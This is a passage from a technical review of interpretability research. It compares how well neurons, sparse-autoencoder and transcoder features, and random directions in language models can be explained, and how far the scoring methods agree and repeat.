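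The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as a dense one to predict text equally well. But for 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer of its neurons were enough to recover at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave to its next word, and the median was 12 neurons.

The researchers also trained a dense MLP to imitate one of the sparse ones. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons, so ordinary neurons can be hard to explain because they mix many simpler units. But an autoencoder didn't reliably recover those units. Even with the right number of features and sparsity, its writing directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the closest sparse neurons. A transcoder, which has access to the block's input, reached 0.709. If a network's neurons are already sparse, replacing them with learned features may lose a good description of the network.

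The model is tiny and its stories are simple, so the score of 0.866 doesn't carry over to larger language models. The paper also doesn't compare its neurons with random directions. Its result shows how much a network's design can change the neuron scores used to measure the gap.

### Learned features that resemble neurons

Some learned features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They looked for features whose reading and writing directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In late layers, these neuron-like features accounted for over half of all feature activations.

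Neuron-like features made up a much smaller share of the dictionaries than of activations, because they were on average more than ten times as active as other features. In late layers of the Gemma models, they were 6% of the features in the smallest model and 37% in the largest. Studies of explanation scores usually sample features without regard to how often they activate, so most of the features in such a sample may not be neuron-like.

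Neuron-like features are also sparser than the neurons they resemble. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical feature was active about a third as often as its neuron. A feature could therefore get a better explanation score than a neuron with nearly the same direction by leaving out the neuron's weaker activations. This fits the finding that neurons score as well as transcoder features on the excerpts that activate them most strongly, but worse over their whole range of activations.

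The remaining features were less reproducible. When the researchers trained two transcoders with 262,000 features from different random starts, only about 20,000 features had a close match in the other run, and 62% of those were neuron-like. In one common design, the other features stayed fairly close to their random starts, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. The similarity varied with the training method, and in a different design most active features turned far from their starting directions. Still, the result from the common design resembles what Korznikov and colleagues saw early in training.

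Features that aren't neuron-like can still be useful. For specific two-word phrases, the strongest example for the best transcoder feature contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the strongest example for the best neuron almost never did. A Gemma model represented "red" with three neurons that each had several meanings, and some transcoder features combined neurons to isolate the colour. Learned features can therefore have an advantage that no threshold on single neurons would provide, especially for rare and narrow concepts.

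Evidence about what the network uses is more favourable to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, which are small groups of units that together produce a behaviour. The task was to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" after a singular or plural subject. To test a circuit C, they replaced the activations of all other units with their averages and computed

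$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the model's preference for the right verb form, M is the intact model and ∅ is the model with every unit averaged out. If the preference is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything averaged out and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. They also checked that averaging out the circuit alone removed the preference.

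About 200 MLP neurons were enough for almost perfect results on both tests, so circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of learned features. Circuits made of the MLP block's output coordinates were around 100 times larger. These coordinates, like those of the residual stream, have no activation function applied to each one separately, so using them to represent neurons in a comparison makes neurons look worse than they are.

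Arora and colleagues measured how many units a behaviour needs, not how well a language model can explain each one. A circuit could consist of 200 neurons that each have several meanings and get poor explanation scores. Their result weakens the claim that neurons are the wrong units for studying a network's computation, but it doesn't change the gap in explanation scores.

For comparisons with neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend counting about 64 neurons as active on each token and treating positive and negative activations as separate units. The same treatment would suit random directions in the same layer. If it raised their scores as much as neurons' scores, the improvement would come from the threshold alone, and the gap between neurons and random directions would stay the same.

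## Whether the scores agree

Two scoring methods can agree about which individual units score high without agreeing about the size of the gap between kinds of unit, and vice versa. Suppose two methods both score learned features 0.2 above random directions on average, but within each kind their scores are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 0.07. Over an equal mixture of the two kinds, the scores would still have a correlation of about 0.67, even though a learned feature's score under one method wouldn't help predict its score under the other. Conversely, two methods could rank the features of a dictionary identically but disagree about the gap between learned features and neurons, because one method adds a fixed amount to every learned feature's score and nothing to the neurons' scores.

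### Agreement on individual learned features

Paulo and colleagues applied five methods to the same 800 explanations of learned features, taken from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. These are the Spearman rank correlations between the scores:

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
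| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Simulation and fuzzing both depend on which token is active, and they agree well. Embedding and surprisal depend on the whole passage, and they agree well with each other but not with simulation. Detection lies between the two pairs. Simulation has the lowest average correlation with the other four scores, at 0.41. Paulo and colleagues describe surprisal as the least correlated score, but it averages 0.47, and its correlation of 0.79 with embedding is the highest in the table.

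A weak simulator accounts for a little of the disagreement. On a subset of 100 features, replacing Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised simulation's correlation with fuzzing from 0.69 to 0.75 and with embedding from 0.14 to 0.21. Its other two correlations rose by similar amounts.

Changing the judge model usually matters less than changing the task. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, four of the larger language models scored 56 features, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.91. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.65. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way of training sparse autoencoders, used a test similar to detection and scored it with both GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. The two models' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on how the autoencoder was trained.

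The five methods also scored the same explanations, so a poor explanation would tend to lower all five scores. The correlations therefore measure agreement about how well an explanation fits a feature, which is not quite the same as agreement about how interpretable the feature is.

### Two features on which the scores disagree

An explanation of one layer 8 feature as responding to URLs that contain query parameters scored 0.97 in fuzzing but only 0.19 in simulation. In fuzzing, the marks were either on part of a URL or on unrelated text, so the scorer could answer correctly just by recognising a URL. Simulation requires predicting which pieces of the URL activate the feature, which the explanation doesn't specify. The scores differed this much even though fuzzing and simulation have one of the highest correlations in the table.

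A feature in layer 16 shows the opposite pattern, scoring 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 in simulation. Its explanation covers verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate movement. This is nearly useless for predicting which tokens activate the feature. In one passage the feature activates on "to close down", but the simulator predicted activity on "waited" and on a later "to". The explanation does roughly fit the activating passages as a whole. Most of them mention movement of some kind, so their embeddings are close to the explanation's.

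### Agreement with human ratings

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 of the explanations against passages, with at least five passages for each explanation and about 700 in total. Raters chose from four options, ranging from "not related to the text" to one saying that the explanation describes the activation of the tokens. The Spearman correlation with the average human rating was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding.

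With 81 explanations, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.72, so fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be due to chance. The drop to surprisal and embedding is too large to be due to chance, but it partly reflects what the raters had to judge. The top rating required an explanation to account for the active tokens, and neither surprisal nor embedding uses the active token's position. If the raters had rated only how well an explanation captured the subject of a passage, embedding might have done better.

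### Why neurons and random directions could differ

All these correlations come from learned features. They need not hold for neurons or random directions, partly because noise lowers a correlation more when the units hardly differ. If two methods' scores would have a correlation of ρ without noise, and a fraction R₁ of the variance in one score and R₂ in the other reflects real differences between units, the observed correlation is

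$$r = \rho \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

If ρ = 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.72 when both fractions are 0.8 and 0.09 when both are 0.1. Random directions are probably close to the second case. The middle half of the random top-k dictionary's fuzzing scores spans 0.10, slightly less than the 0.12 for shuffled explanations, so there is little sign of real differences among the random directions. Two methods could give random directions the same low average score and still have a correlation near zero across individual directions.

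Simulation and embedding scores might agree better for neurons than for learned features, where their correlation is 0.28. A neuron that stays active throughout a passage can get a high simulation score if the simulator just recognises the right passages, and recognising the right passages also raises the embedding score. No one has published the five-way comparison for neurons, so this is untested.

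### The gaps on a common scale

Detection and fuzzing have scores for all three kinds of unit in Gemma 2 9B, which makes it possible to compare the gaps. One way is to place the neurons on a scale from 0, the median of the random dictionary, to 1, the median of the learned features:

$$q = \frac{m_{\text{neurons}} - m_{\text{random}}}{m_{\text{learned}} - m_{\text{random}}}$$

With the 32 most active neurons per token and the larger dictionary, q is 0.07/0.21, or a third, under fuzzing and 0.05/0.20, or a quarter, under detection. This difference is too small to count as a disagreement, because the published medians have two decimal places and rounding alone allows any value from 0.29 to 0.38 for fuzzing and from 0.20 to 0.30 for detection. Counting the 256 most active neurons instead lowers q to 0.19 under fuzzing and 0.15 under detection, so the sparsity rule matters more here than the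 choice between fuzzing and detection.

The fraction q doesn't take into account how much the scores of each kind overlap. A standardised gap does, because it divides the difference between two medians by a typical spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, the interquartile range is about 1.35 standard deviations, so for two kinds of unit A and B

$$d = \frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{(s_A^2 + s_B^2)/2}}, \qquad s = \frac{\mathrm{IQR}}{1.35}$$

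For fuzzing, the interquartile range is 0.16 for the neurons and 0.10 for the random dictionary. This gives standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.07, and a standardised gap of 0.7. The last two columns show the probability, calculated from each gap, that a randomly chosen unit of the first kind outscores one of the second.

| Comparison in Gemma 2 9B | Gap, fuzzing | Gap, detection | Probability, fuzzing | Probability, detection |
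|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons and random dictionary | 0.7 | 0.7 | 69% | 68% |
| Learned features and neurons | 1.1 | 1.2 | 78% | 79% |
| Learned features and random dictionary | 1.9 | 1.6 | 91% | 87% |

The two methods agree closely on the first two rows. They differ somewhat on the third because detection scores vary more between learned features.

The calculation depends on the scores following a bell curve, and some of the published ones clearly don't. For the residual-stream features in Llama 3.1 8B, the median detection score is 0.83, much closer to the upper quartile of 0.85 than to the lower quartile of 0.68. The spread also includes scoring noise, so a method that uses fewer test passages would have smaller standardised gaps even for the same units.

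The detection-style test in SAEBench may rank neurons quite differently. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) replaced the weights of a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder with random ones and set a threshold that made its units as sparse on average as the trained features. The trained features scored 0.790 and the random units 0.694. A scorer can get 0.71 on this test by always answering "no", so these random units are about as hard to explain as the test can measure.

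Ye and colleagues used the same test in the next layer of the same model. Combining the two studies gives a q of about 0.9 for their top-10 neurons and 0.2 for their unrestricted ones. These estimates are rough because Chanin's random units read the residual stream, while the neurons are in an MLP block. Still, they suggest that the order is more certain than where neurons fall in it.

Even that position is unsettled for simulation scores. The residual-stream coordinates of Pythia-70M scored about the same as random directions in one study and about the same as learned features in its predecessor. These results would put q at opposite ends of the scale.

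### Which methods have covered which units

Only simulation, detection and fuzzing have published scores for neurons, learned features and random directions in the same model. "None" in the table means no one has published scores for that kind of unit.

| Method | Neurons | Learned features | Random directions | Broadest comparison within one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three, Pythia-70M |
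| Detection | Yes | Yes | With a sparsity rule | All three, Gemma 2 9B |
| Fuzzing | Yes | Yes | With a sparsity rule | All three, Gemma 2 9B |
| Rubric for activating text | Yes | Yes | None | Neurons and learned features, Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Embedding | None | Yes | None | Learned features only |
| Surprisal | None | Correlations only | None | Learned features only |
| Intruder test on passages | None | Yes | None | Learned features only |
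| Ablation scoring | Yes | None | None | Neurons only |
| Intervention score | None | Yes | With a sparsity rule | Learned features and random directions, Gemma 2 9B |
| Choosing the amplified text | Yes | Yes | None | One kind per model |

Gaps in the published scores limit what the agreement between fuzzing and detection can show. The two methods have a rank correlation of 0.73 across learned features, and in Gemma they used the same explanations and scorer model. Embedding and surprisal have the lowest correlations with simulation and fuzzing, so they are the methods most likely to give a different picture of how far apart neurons, learned features and random directions score. But nobody has published scores from either method for neurons or random directions.

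### How repeatable a single unit's score is

If a method's scores are inconsistent, they can't agree well with another method's. Van der Ben and colleagues, who found simulation scores unstable between draws, also tested detection, fuzzing and purity in the same study. Purity measures whether a feature's strongest activations fall on text that fits the explanation. Their learned features came from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model. They varied the corpus, the random draw of activating passages, the explainer, and the wording of the explanation.

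Their coefficient of repeatability is the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where the first variance is between features and the second is between repeated scores of the same feature. By the convention they follow, a value below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good. An estimate can come out slightly negative when the true value is near zero. Each cell gives Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

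| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation had little effect on the scores, except in fuzzing, but changing the passages had a large effect. For one Pythia feature, five draws produced nearly identical explanations about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Because the explanations barely differed, that spread must have come from the passages.

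A feature may behave differently in computer code than in an encyclopaedia, so a low coefficient for the corpus isn't necessarily a fault. But the scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text, so specialisation is a less likely explanation there.

The highest-scoring features changed too. In Pythia, the published overlaps between the top tens from two draws work out to about 0.3 shared features for simulation, 0.9 for detection and two for fuzzing. With 239 features, two unrelated top tens would share 0.4 on average. When only the wording changed, nine of detection's top ten stayed the same. Part of detection's instability must come from ties. The test used ten active and ten silent passages, so the score moves in steps of 0.05, and many features near the top have the same score.

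Some of the instability is probably specific to this pipeline:

- The simulation prompt asks for one number per passage rather than one per token. A correlation over 10 or 20 passages has a sampling error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, about as large as the spread between features within a draw.
- The average fuzzing score was only 0.51 to 0.57 across the two models, so there were few real differences between features for the coefficient to detect. The wrong marks were in passages that activate the feature, as in EleutherAI's 2024 version, which scorers also found very hard.

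Jev's token-by-token scores on stored snippets and on natural windows had a rank correlation of 0.73, which supports the first point. By comparing halves of each set, Chen estimated that noise would have limited this correlation to about 0.9. But that comparison used the same explanations throughout, whereas each new draw in the other study also produced a new explanation.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the effects of the four pipeline choices with that of the autoencoder's design, using three designs for each model. Design accounted for at most 3% of the variance they attributed to these five sources, except for detection in Apertus, where it accounted for 15%. A small difference in scores between autoencoders from different papers could therefore easily come from the papers' pipelines.

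Scores differ more between neurons, learned features and random directions than between these designs. In Pythia, the largest difference between two designs was 0.44 standard deviations, in simulation scores. The standardised gap between learned features and neurons in Gemma is more than twice as large, although it was measured with different tests.

### Why averages can still be compared

Averaging reduces errors that are independent between units. If scores have a standard deviation of s, the average of n units has a standard error of s/√n, even when the differences between individual units are pure noise. If a study scores 500 neurons and 500 learned features, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.14, the difference between their averages has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 0.016, which is far smaller than the fuzzing gap of 0.14 in Gemma.

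Direct measurements are consistent with this. Chanin ran SAEBench's test five times on one unchanged Gemma 2 2B autoencoder, drawing 1,000 features each time. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. Chanin calculates that a difference between two single runs must exceed 0.016 to be reliable. Scores for three other autoencoders, including one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama 3.1 8B, varied about as much or slightly less.

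But averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every unit in the same way. The draws of van der Ben and colleagues contain a striking example, although they describe average scores as stable under most conditions. These are the averages for each draw:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia-160M | Simulation, Apertus-8B | Detection, Pythia-160M | Detection, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
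| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

With 239 features in Pythia, independent errors would move the average simulation score by only a few hundredths. It actually moves by 0.65, in almost the same pattern in two unrelated models. Purity follows a similar pattern, but fuzzing and detection scores hardly move. The paper doesn't discuss the pattern, but one possible cause is that each draw took passages from the same ranks, in the same order, for every feature. If so, the simulation and purity scores could depend on that order, because both use the strength of activations.

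The shared shift also partly explains the low coefficient for simulation, because a change in the average lowers the intraclass correlation. In Pythia, the shift accounts for about two fifths of the total variance across the five draws. The shift doesn't explain why the top tens didn't overlap, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

The measured gap between two kinds of unit is the true gap plus the difference between the two kinds' shared errors, so the errors cancel if they are equal. Testing both kinds on the same corpus with the same sampling procedure makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. For example, switching from web text to code might affect learned features differently from random directions, because learned features depend on the autoencoder's training data.

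The shifts between corpora indicate how much this could matter. Van der Ben and colleagues found the following ranges in Pythia across the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code. Their detection and fuzzing scores are AUROCs, which equal balanced accuracy when the answers are yes or no, so the ranges are on the same scale as the gaps in Gemma.

| Method | Range of averages across corpora, Pythia-160M | Neurons above random dictionary, Gemma 2 9B | Learned features above neurons, Gemma 2 9B |
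|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Simulation | 0.14 | No score for either | No score for neurons |

Paulo and colleagues found a shift of similar size in Gemma when they used the Pile instead of their usual web corpus. The median detection score of learned features rose from 0.74 to 0.76.

Even if the scores of learned features shifted by 0.03 or 0.04 and those of neurons did not, most of the gap between them would remain. A shift of the same size would remove more than half of the gap between neurons and random directions. Nobody has measured how the scores of neurons or random directions change between corpora, so this smaller gap could be specific to the text Paulo and colleagues used.
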